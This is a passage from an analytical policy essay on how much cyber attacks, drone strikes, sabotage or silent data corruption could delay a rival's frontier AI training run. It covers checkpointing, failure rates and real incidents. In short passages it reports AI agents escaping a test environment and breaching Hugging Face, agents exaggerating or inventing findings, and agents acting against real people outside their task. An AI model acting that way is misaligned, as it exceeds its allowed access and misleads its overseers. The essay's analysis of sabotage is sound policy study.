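The Zero Energy results still provide little evidence about breaking in from outside. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. The network had automatic security software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

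An active defence can make AI attackers much less successful. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that their success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the configuration, when an automated defender changed the network's rules during an attack. The company sells such defences, so its figures need independent confirmation.

Zero Energy's goal was also narrow. A model succeeded when it gained administrator control of the research part of the network, and it didn't have to disrupt anything. The intruder at the large Polish heat and power plant had roughly that level of access in December 2025, through privileged accounts, and still failed to wipe the plant's data.

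### Unknown flaws in real software

AI has a better record at finding software flaws, because researchers can test this on real programs. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in major open-source projects (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, *The End of the Gray Zone?*, 2026). Some of the projects had already been through years of automated testing.

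In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. The classification doesn't estimate how long a real operation would take. Separate tests by the security firm Irregular partly support the classification. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices, and that its successful runs cost less.

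Ordinary users can't get all of this capability. OpenAI says the public version of Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A major power could probably train its own model without such safeguards, or obtain special access from a domestic company.

### Intrusions that AI agents carried out

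In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code software against about 30 organisations around the world. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, people still chose the targets, reviewed the agents' findings and approved further actions. The agents exploited existing security gaps, and sometimes exaggerated or invented their findings. The campaign's purpose was espionage, and its effect is unknown.

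Another Chinese campaign, against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam, used Claude as an adviser and programmer at almost every stage. It lasted nine months, according to Bahrami and colleagues. The attackers were collecting intelligence, so they may have had no reason to finish sooner. But the case shows that an operation can use AI throughout and still take months.

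The intrusion at Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, was an accident. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities in July 2026 when they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to complete their assigned task. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents were fast and capable enough to breach a real company, but OpenAI didn't know what they were doing at the time. A state trying to stop one prohibited training run without touching lawful ones could not accept that lack of oversight.

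Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced on 27 November that some of its online services were down, and later confirmed a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The investigation hasn't finished, so nobody can yet say whether AI shortened the preparation. The NCSC had already seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it said exploited familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

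### Can AI tailor an attack?

Bahrami and colleagues make the most ambitious case that AI hacking tools can remove the need for long preparation. They argue that Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control reflects the limits of human operators, and that AI can reduce it by adapting to the target during the operation. They also argue that an AI system running all the time could watch a rival's network, adjust when its configuration changed and keep several ways in. If so, an attacker would lose less when the rival replaced its cluster.

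Most of the contributors work for companies that build offensive AI or sell AI security, and they concede that no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign is public. Their strongest case is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70 per cent in December 2023, although Iran had two years between the attacks to improve its defences. Bahrami and colleagues infer that AI helps Israel keep access to so many Iranian systems, because people could not track every change. But their direct evidence of Israeli AI concerns intelligence processing and the selection of military targets. They also think the June 2025 attack on the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex required years of deep access, so even their preferred examples involved long preparation.

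AI may be more useful for tailoring an attack to an AI cluster than to a petrol network or power station, because AI models already write and debug the kind of software that runs on clusters, and an attacker with its own accelerators could rehearse on similar equipment. The best published evidence comes from Cooling Tower, a small, undefended test range where the model began with access. Mythos Preview failed there in April before it reached the industrial equipment, so the result doesn't measure its skill with unfamiliar machinery.

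### Approval takes as long as before

Faster hacking does little to speed up approval, because approval is a political decision. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as moving at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. AI could help planners compare options sooner. In a July 2026 exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, an AI agent played Beijing against members of Congress and changed its targets in response to their defences. The game covered the choice of targets but not how long the hacking would take.

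Autonomous agents may also give leaders more to worry about. Just Security recommends that a senior official authorise any high-risk attack by a highly autonomous system, with a written assessment of the risks. After agents acted against real people outside their task, AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests until it had tightened its controls, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. A government would have at least as much reason for caution before releasing agents into a nuclear-armed rival's data centre.

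### Defenders use the same tools

AI can also remove access that an attacker relies on. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that was known only to attackers, who were about to exploit it. Google repaired the flaw 48 hours after detecting it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 86 per cent of the flaws, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and repaired 68 per cent, according to Bahrami and colleagues.

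The effect on pre-positioned access could be large. In the earlier invented example, a foothold had an 11 per cent chance of surviving three years. If AI-assisted searches doubled the yearly chance of discovery to 40 per cent, and the rival replaced equipment as often as before, that probability would fall to

(0.6 × 0.6)³ ≈ 0.05.

Fixing software flaws doesn't remove every intruder, though. Volt Typhoon kept its access largely with stolen passwords, which still work after an organisation updates its software. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents among large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began through one of four routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

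CNAS judges that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, but gives three reasons why attackers may gain more in future. The most capable AI is becoming expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to use it on every system, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Agents could carry out whole attacks at machine speed. And attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can, especially attackers who don't mind collateral damage. Bahrami and colleagues also think the attacker has the advantage, because it chooses the time and target and needs only one way in, while rules and procurement slow down the defender's use of AI.

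These arguments are stronger for a hospital or a water utility than for a frontier AI developer. A developer training a prohibited model has enormous computing power and probably some of the best AI models in its country, and it can concentrate its defences on one cluster. A state enforcing an agreement also needs to avoid collateral damage, so CNAS's third reason only partly applies to it. Just Security considers the overall effect on attack and defence unclear. I expect AI to narrow the attacker's advantage against this kind of target or even reverse it, although no published test has compared attackers and defenders in this setting.

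### How far could a lead time of months shrink?

If AI had let Sandworm reach the controls of Ukraine's power grid in a week instead of five months, the 2015 attack would still have taken more than 14 months, because the hackers needed that long to learn to operate the controls. Faster access saves a lot of time only if hackers can also tailor the attack to the target faster.

Sandworm's 2022 attack is a better guide to what a practised attacker can do, because tailoring may have taken as little as two months. In the earlier example of a 120-day training run, leaders decide to attack on day 40. If access took a week and tailoring took two months, the attack would land on about day 107, with 13 days of training left. If AI also halved the tailoring time, it would land on about day 77, with 43 days left. A lead time of one to two months is therefore plausible for a state that already knows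 similar systems and faces a defence no better than Ukraine's. An attacker could plausibly break into a weakly defended network in a few days, but no published evidence supports that figure for disrupting a frontier cluster.

The most useful new evidence would be a test against a skilled security team in which the agent has to cause a specified disruption without affecting anything else. A public record of AI-run sabotage, with dates, would also help, since the known campaigns were mostly espionage. AISI plans to isolate Zero Energy's network better and to test models that start outside it as well as inside, according to Mathur. These changes would improve estimates of how long it takes to gain access, but the time needed to tailor an attack to a training cluster would remain a guess.

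## How much of a training run is lost when it is interrupted?

A large training run loses about 20 minutes or less in an ordinary interruption. The developer restarts from its latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then. Developers of the largest models restart this way several times a day. The loss can reach hours or days if they cannot find the fault, no longer trust their recent checkpoints or lose the whole site. Those cases matter most to a state that wants to delay a rival's run.

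### How a run saves its work and resumes

In each step of a training run, the accelerators process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's weights slightly. A step takes about 20 seconds on average at Meta's largest scale, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

To resume a run, a developer needs a checkpoint that holds the weights, the optimiser state and the run's position in the training data. The optimiser state is a record of recent adjustments to each weight, which common training methods use to work out the next adjustment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for engineers, also lists the step number, the settings that control the size of each adjustment, and the state of the random number generators.

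*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that developers usually save a checkpoint every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. Meta saves every 100 steps, which is about 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that saving more often is difficult because the files are very large and the storage network is often slower than the one that links the accelerators.

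*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each accelerator used to train Meta's Llama 3 saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. Even if all 16,384 accelerators had saved the maximum, a checkpoint would have come to about 66 terabytes, which Meta's storage system could write in roughly half a minute.

Developers keep copies of their checkpoints in several places. ByteDance stores them in the memory and on the drives of the training machines, and backs each one up on another machine that the same fault is unlikely to affect. A slower copy in shared storage protects against the loss of many machines at once. The team that trained models on Aurora, an American supercomputer, kept two checkpoints so that one would stay valid if a failure interrupted the writing of the other (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026)).

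To resume, the developer has to notice the failure, find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect the accelerators, load the checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. A crashed program can often restart on the same machine, but a failure of unknown cause means restarting the whole job on newly assigned machines, according to *MoFa* (2025). When a machine reports a clear error, ByteDance needs about a minute to detect the failure and 2 to 15 minutes to locate it. Restarting often takes more than ten minutes on about 10,000 accelerators. Connecting the accelerators takes longer as a cluster grows, and at Meta it took 17 seconds for 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds for 98,000.

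### Large runs already fail every few hours

During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 accelerators, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and 47 planned ones. It still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. If that share held for the whole 54 days, Meta lost less than 17 minutes on average to each of the 466 interruptions, even counting all the time spent writing checkpoints. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automated tools handled the rest.

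Engineers use the term "goodput" for the share of time a system spends making useful progress. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that spends 10 per cent of its time recovering and so keeps 90 per cent of its normal throughput. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has the most detailed public figures for a run at frontier scale. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour.

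| Run | Accelerators | Time spent on useful training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | Over 90% | Full-scale run |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 97% | Three-month run |
| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Production runs |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93.4% | Full-scale run |
| Meta's largest test | 98,000 | 80% | Calculated from one short test |

Developers do not all measure the useful share of a training run in the same way. The Gemini 2.5 figure includes all the time the chips spent computing, but about 4.5 per cent of the steps were repeats or returns to an earlier state. Without those steps, the useful share is about 89 per cent.

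Larger clusters fail more often, though not always in proportion to their size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024 accelerators and 2.7 hours for 16,000. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for 100,000. If each failure stops the whole run for ten minutes, eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, remain for training. The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. Meta's 32,000-accelerator job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, would be interrupted every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

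Less prepared developers have lost much more. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes an earlier run that should have taken about 25 days but took 57, because failures wasted more than half the time. A violator building its first large cluster might be closer to that case than to Google's. For an experienced developer, however, a brief outage would be something its engineers and software already handle every day.

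### How often should a developer save?

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work a developer loses at each failure. The Young-Daly rule, which Young published in 1974 and Daly refined in 2006, gives the interval that best balances these losses of time and work. Let W be the time to write a checkpoint, F the average time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints.

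Writing takes up a fraction W/T of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, so repeated work takes up T/(2F). The total is

W/T + T/(2F).

This total is smallest when the two parts are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows, which gives

T = √(2 × W × F).

If a checkpoint takes one minute to write and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Llama 3, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Writing checkpoints and repeating lost work then each take about 5 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent in total. Restarts of ten minutes each would add about 5 per cent more. Daly's version of the rule adds the recovery time to the time between failures, but here that changes the best interval by only half a minute.

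One more interruption would delay this run by roughly 20 minutes, including about ten minutes of lost work and the time to restart. Even an attacker who struck just before the next save would destroy only 19 minutes of work. In the earlier example of a 120-day run with 80 days left, an attacker using only such interruptions would need about 500 of them, more than six a day, to delay the result by a week. That would nearly double the rate at which Llama 3's training run failed without any attacker.

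The rule is only a rough guide. It assumes that the failure rate and the time needed to write a checkpoint are constant. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) cautions that it works only if writing a checkpoint takes much less time than the gap between failures. Recovery must also be short compared with that gap, so the rule does not suit a run that fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart.

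The loss also depends on whether checkpoints halt training or are written in the background, a distinction made in *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013). ByteDance uses the background method to save a copy in memory after every step, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. An interruption then loses only seconds of work, and nearly all the lost time goes to diagnosis and restarting. But copies in memory do not survive a power cut, so an outage of the whole cluster would force the run to resume from its latest copy on a drive or in shared storage.

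### What makes the loss larger

The total loss is the work done since the checkpoint the developer resumes from, plus the time needed to find the fault, repair it and restart. In the worked example, the lost work and the restart make up most of the loss, because the developer finds the fault quickly and has a spare machine ready.

Diagnosis can take much longer when a fault produces no error message. More than 10 per cent of incidents at ByteDance were silent in this way, such as runs that froze or slowed down. Engineers took over an hour and a half to diagnose one frozen run by hand, and in another case they took more than eight hours of testing to find accelerators that were making calculation errors. Meta traced 37 interruptions of its 32,000-accelerator job to seven faulty machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

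An interruption can be short even when the investigation is long. When one ByteDance run froze, the software replaced all six suspect machines with spares and restarted the run. Engineers then tested the six in the background for several days and found two were defective. A developer with enough spare machines can handle some sabotage the same way, without knowing it was sabotage.

If the developer suspects an attack, it may want to find the intruder before it restarts. The delay depends partly on how much risk it will accept. A government racing to finish a prohibited model might restart within the hour and search its systems while the run continues, whereas a company worried about theft might keep the cluster off for days. None of these published accounts of large runs describes a recovery from a deliberate attack.

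A developer can lose even more work if it stops trusting its checkpoints. If it learns that an intruder has been in its cluster for three weeks and decides to trust nothing saved in that time, it loses three weeks of work, even if its latest checkpoint is only minutes old. Damaged equipment or corrupted results could give it a reason to go back that far.

The developer must also have kept an older copy. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends keeping only the last three checkpoints, which at its suggested intervals would cover half an hour at most. The Aurora team kept older copies of the model so it could return to a point where training was going well. Storage should not prevent a large developer from keeping older copies too. Meta's system for Llama 3 had a capacity of 240 petabytes, enough for more than 3,600 checkpoints even at the maximum size of 66 terabytes, though it also had to store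 other data.

Spare machines like those at ByteDance and Google would not help if a building lost power or cooling, because they would go down too. ByteDance aims to have enough spares in 99 per cent of cases, but it calculates the number by assuming that machines fail independently. Google's Ironwood clusters have 9,216 chips, so a cluster running four jobs of 2,048 chips each has 1,024 to spare, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

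The run would then lose at least the length of the outage, the work since the last durable checkpoint and the time to restart. No developer in the table reports such an outage, so there is no good measure of how long a cluster of this size takes to recover. If the outage lasted six hours, like the 2015 power cut in western Ukraine, and the run resumed within an hour from a checkpoint 30 minutes old, it would lose up to seven and a half hours, or about 0.3 per cent of a 120-day run. The developer could shorten the delay by moving a checkpoint to another cluster, if it had one that was large enough and available.

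### Runs spread over many machines and sites

The figures so far are mostly for pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. Developers now spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and a separate group of accelerators adjusts the weights.

Interruptions lose less work in reinforcement learning. The machines that generate attempts need only a copy of the current weights, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that one can restart in less than a minute. Losing some of them slows the run without stopping it. The accelerators that adjust the weights still need checkpoints, and if they all stop, learning stops. The guide gives design advice for a system of 512 accelerators and doesn't report measurements from a frontier run, so the size of this advantage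 at larger scale is uncertain.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres at once, with all the chips working in step. When a group of chips failed, the others carried on at about 97 per cent of full speed. Reorganising the run took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the older method of waiting for replacements. The newer method sometimes failed, and Google lost about as much time to those rare cases as to all the routine reorganisations put together. Google describes local failures but not the effect of losing a whole data centre.

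Meta has tested a similar method on 98,000 accelerators in four buildings. Salpekar and colleagues divided them into 12 groups and deliberately shut one down. Training stopped for about three minutes, then continued on the other 11 groups. It stalled again for about 100 seconds when the missing group returned.

The researchers calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes, the method would raise useful training time from 44 to 80 per cent. They assume that each 18 minutes includes eight at full strength, seven with 11 groups training and three with training paused. But the pauses they measured add up to nearly five minutes, and the three-minute figure seems to include improvements that Meta had not yet retested at full scale. With the measured pauses, the same calculation gives about 72 per cent.

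Looser links between sites could protect a run further. In Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo method, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates in the background, so no group has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, where something breaks more than once a minute. With eight loosely linked groups, 88 per cent of the computing time is useful, compared with 58 per cent for a single system that can continue with fewer chips and 27 per cent for one that cannot.

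The largest model DeepMind trained this way in its main experiments had 9 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports one with 12 billion, trained across four regions of the United States over fairly ordinary network connections. In tests, the run continued after losing whole groups, which rejoined when they recovered. The final models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but frontier models are far larger.

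Other work on loosely linked training is at an earlier stage. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports what it calls a proof of concept, in which a small model was trained across three supercomputers. Sites dropped out four times, but no training data was lost or used twice. The model was noticeably worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 34.7 against 28.2. Recovery methods in general have rarely been compared independently. *FailBench* (2026) found no earlier study that tested them side by side on the same cluster, and its own tests used eight accelerators.

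If loosely linked training works at frontier scale, an outage at one of eight equal sites would slow the run by about an eighth until that site recovered. To stop the run completely, an attacker would have to disrupt all eight sites at once.

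## Would damaged equipment or hidden corruption set a run back further?

Damaged equipment or hidden corruption would probably set a run back further, because checkpoints protect less well against both. A violator whose machines are wrecked keeps its saved work but may wait months for working machines to continue the run. Hidden corruption spoils the work saved after it begins, so the violator later has to throw that work away. Either delay could also be short. A violator with a second cluster can move the run there, and a developer that tests its model often may catch the corruption within hours.

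### Seven months of repairs in the Gulf

The best evidence about physical damage comes from Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit two of the centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from the water used on the fires (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

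Amazon's estimates of how long recovery would take kept getting longer. At first it expected only that repairs would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April it still expected recovery to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). In mid-September it gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain, where damage to a second site in April had taken the whole region offline. It also gave up on data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, which are separate data centres meant to back each other up, and was still repairing the other two. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, Amazon had set no completion date and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western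 firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026)).

Damage to the building explains the long delay better than the number of broken servers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal Amazon document, obtained by Business Insider, about a Dubai site that took a direct hit. The document lists 14 server racks out of service and five more affected. But the building was badly damaged, water had got in and the cooling had failed. Before customers could return, Amazon had to repair and dry out the building, replace electrical and cooling equipment, and agree safe access with the local authorities.

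The Gulf repairs are an imperfect guide to how quickly a violator's cluster would recover. Attacks continued during the repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz slowed shipments of heavy equipment. Amazon could also send its customers elsewhere, so it had less reason to hurry than a government racing to finish a model. These differences suggest that a violator would recover faster. On the other hand, AI data centres are much larger than the cloud sites Iran hit, and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

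The biggest difference is that a drone sets a building on fire, while a cyber attack can cause physical damage only by making equipment damage itself. Stuxnet seems to have needed months to do this, and Sandworm failed when it tried to do it to Kyiv's grid in 2016. Seven months is therefore closer to what a government could expect from a kinetic attack than from a cyber attack.

Amazon reported on its services, not on individual parts, so the Gulf repairs don't show how long accelerators, cooling and power equipment each take to replace. Replacement time depends heavily on what the developer has in stock. ByteDance and Google keep spare machines that can join a run within minutes, but a developer is less likely to keep spare cooling equipment for a whole building. Tahir Gok, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, blames many of the Gulf's supply delays on the volume of data centre construction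 worldwide, and a violator would have to compete for the same equipment.

Other governments could lengthen the wait for replacement equipment by cutting off chip sales in response to the breach. A violator that could not make its own accelerators might then have no supplier. Export controls would therefore add to the delay caused by physical damage, whereas a violator whose cluster still works could finish its run without buying anything.

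### Could another cluster take over?

Some of Amazon's customers recovered from the strikes quickly. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Customers who relied on backups inside the UAE did worse because the strikes took out two of the three zones at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains.

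An AI developer would need a checkpoint stored far from the cluster to resume a run after the cluster was damaged. If the only copies were in the damaged building, a run struck on day 40 would have to start over. But even a large checkpoint is small enough for a major developer to copy elsewhere routinely.

The harder requirement is a second cluster. Let L be the training time left when the attack lands, R the time needed for repairs, and s the speed of the replacement cluster as a share of the original's. If the repairs finish before the replacement cluster could complete the run, the violator moves back and the delay is

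R × (1 − s).

Otherwise the run finishes on the replacement cluster, and the delay is

L/s − L.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 80 days of training remain. The 120-day repair matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took four months. The 210-day repair is about as long as the Gulf sites had already been down by October.

| Speed of the replacement cluster | Delay if repairs take 30 days | Delay if repairs take 120 days | Delay if repairs take 210 days |
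|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 30 days | 120 days | 210 days |
| A quarter of the original | 23 days | 90 days | 158 days |
| Half of the original | 15 days | 60 days | 80 days |
| Same as the original | None | None | None |

These figures leave out the time to move the run, which could be days, or much longer if the second cluster uses a different kind of chip. With a replacement cluster at half speed, a seven-month repair would still delay the run by less than three months. A major AI developer probably has such a cluster, because it also needs accelerators to serve its existing models. Diverting them would reduce revenue, but a government determined to finish the run might well accept that loss.

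A violator that rescued its accelerators from a damaged site might have no other building suitable for training. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives typical power use as 100 kilowatts or more per rack for training and 15 to 30 for serving finished models. Above about 100 kilowatts, racks need liquid cooling, which older data centres often lack.

### Which resource is scarcest?

Timothy Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Asmeret Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons. They treat a country's data centres as national assets comparable to its air force. Aircraft need airfields, which an enemy can find and attack, and they expect states to keep target lists of each other's data centres as they did of airfields and missile silos in the Cold War. They considered many of these risks hypothetical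 when they began the work in January 2026, two months before Iran's strikes.

The model is a diagram of causes and effects. More accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled staff give a country more AI capability. Growth in capability then causes a shortage of one of these inputs, and the country invests to relieve it. Each input takes a different time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power or water. A rival can slow the process by degrading an input, through means such as physical attack, cyber attack, economic pressure or propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres. In the model, each side can do this to the other.

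Sabotage delays a project more when it destroys a scarce input than a plentiful one. Breaking a tenth of the accelerators would do little to a developer that already had more chips than it could power, while the loss of a power supply could leave all of them idle. Iran could spare the centrifuges it lost at Natanz because it had so many.

Clancy and Naugle's model contains no numbers yet, so it can't predict how long a delay would last. It also assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power, which is a large part of what supporters of MAIM need to prove. They leave poisoned data and tampering with the supply of accelerators for later versions.

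### Errors that nobody notices

An outage is obvious, but a chip can return a wrong answer without any error message, and the run then continues with the error in it. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It happens without sabotage, usually because a hidden defect in a chip shows up only under particular conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the first detailed study of such errors on real faulty machines.

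Corruption could set a run back much further than an interruption because the wasted work accumulates until someone finds the fault. Suppose corruption begins on day 40 and makes all later training worthless. If the developer notices on day 54, spends two days finding the cause and returns to a checkpoint from day 40, it loses 16 days, as much as it would from about 1,150 ordinary interruptions of 20 minutes each. It would lose at least 80 days if it noticed only when the run ended on day 120, but less than a day if it noticed after six hours and found the cause by the next morning.

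The outcome therefore depends on how quickly developers notice the corruption, and they already have experience with silent errors. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the team behind Google's first Gemini models estimated that such errors could affect its training every one to two weeks, and it still finished the models. Many errors do no lasting harm. The 2025 study found that a faulty machine could produce values wrong by a large factor, but generally did so rarely.

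Harmful errors also tend to be detectable. Developers continuously track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a lightweight method that looks for model updates likely to cause a sudden rise in the loss or an invalid numerical result. When it finds one, recomputing the latest step usually repairs the damage, so the developer loses only seconds. The experiments used simulated faults because training on faulty hardware is difficult to arrange and control.

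The size of an error doesn't reliably predict its harm. According to *TrainSDC*, some large errors fade as training continues, while others push later updates in the wrong direction and leave persistent damage. The paper's protection method kept results close to fault-free training when errors were rare. When errors were frequent, it kept training on course while an unprotected run failed altogether. A run that keeps improving, but more slowly than it should, is worse for the developer than one that fails altogether, because it is harder to notice.

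Hidden corruption is a difficult way to cause a long delay. Corruption severe enough to make weeks of training worthless would probably show up in the loss or the model's test scores, and the developer would stop the run. Milder corruption might escape notice but leave a model that is only slightly worse than planned and still above the agreement's limit. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider sabotage of a model's general abilities "relatively straightforward to detect" through performance monitoring and benchmarks. They are probably right about a frontier developer, which tests its model throughout the run and usually has smaller runs to compare it with. But explaining a poor result is harder than detecting it, since bad data or a poor design can also cause one.

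### The ByteDance intern

An insider carried out the nearest real case of sabotaged training. On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a model's training and that it had dismissed him in August. Chen writes in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern belonged to the commercialisation technology team, which works on advertising.

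Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 accelerators and cost ByteDance millions of dollars, but the company called these claims exaggerated, TechNode (2024) reported. Fortune (2024) found posts that put the loss at up to $10 million. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* notes that ByteDance gave no figure of its own. The company said that its online services and commercial projects were unaffected.

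In November the company sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Insurance Journal (2024). It alleged that he had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company shared out its computing resources. For a rough sense of scale, $1.1 million would rent 8,000 accelerators for just under three days at an assumed price of $2 an hour each.

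An intern at ByteDance, one of the world's most experienced AI developers, allegedly interfered with an internal research project for weeks. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If true, this supports the idea that sabotage can pass for ordinary technical trouble for a while. But the engineers probably watched this project less closely than they would a company's largest run. The intern also started with legitimate access and knowledge of the system, which a foreign state would have to acquire. His alleged motive was a grievance, so he had no deadline, unlike a state trying to respond quickly to a breached agreement.

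### An early tool for falsifying calculations

A state may already have tried something similar with scientific computing. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described a sabotage program from 2005 that altered the results of engineering software (SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026)). It introduced small, systematic errors and spread to other computers in the same facility, so repeating a calculation on another machine there would probably give the same wrong answer. The name fast16 also appears in a leaked list of tools that US National Security Agency operators were supposed to leave alone, which hints, but doesn't prove, that the US or an ally made it.

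Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of the targeted programs, which simulate explosions and impacts. The Hacker News reports that the tool acted only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding bomb, so it was almost certainly meant to mislead nuclear weapon designers. The tool is older than the first known version of Stuxnet.

Nobody knows which country's designers the program was meant for, whether it reached them or how much time they lost. There is better evidence that it stayed hidden. Someone submitted it to a public malware-scanning service nearly ten years before SentinelOne's report, and in 2026 only one of the service's scanners flagged it.

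SentinelOne calls fast16 a forerunner of attacks on very expensive computing work, which would include a large training run. But a weapon designer who gets a false result may only be able to check it against another simulation or a physical test. SentinelOne says that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have defeated the attack. AI developers can do something similar with little compute, by loading a checkpoint on a different cluster and testing what the model can do.

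### Poisoned training data

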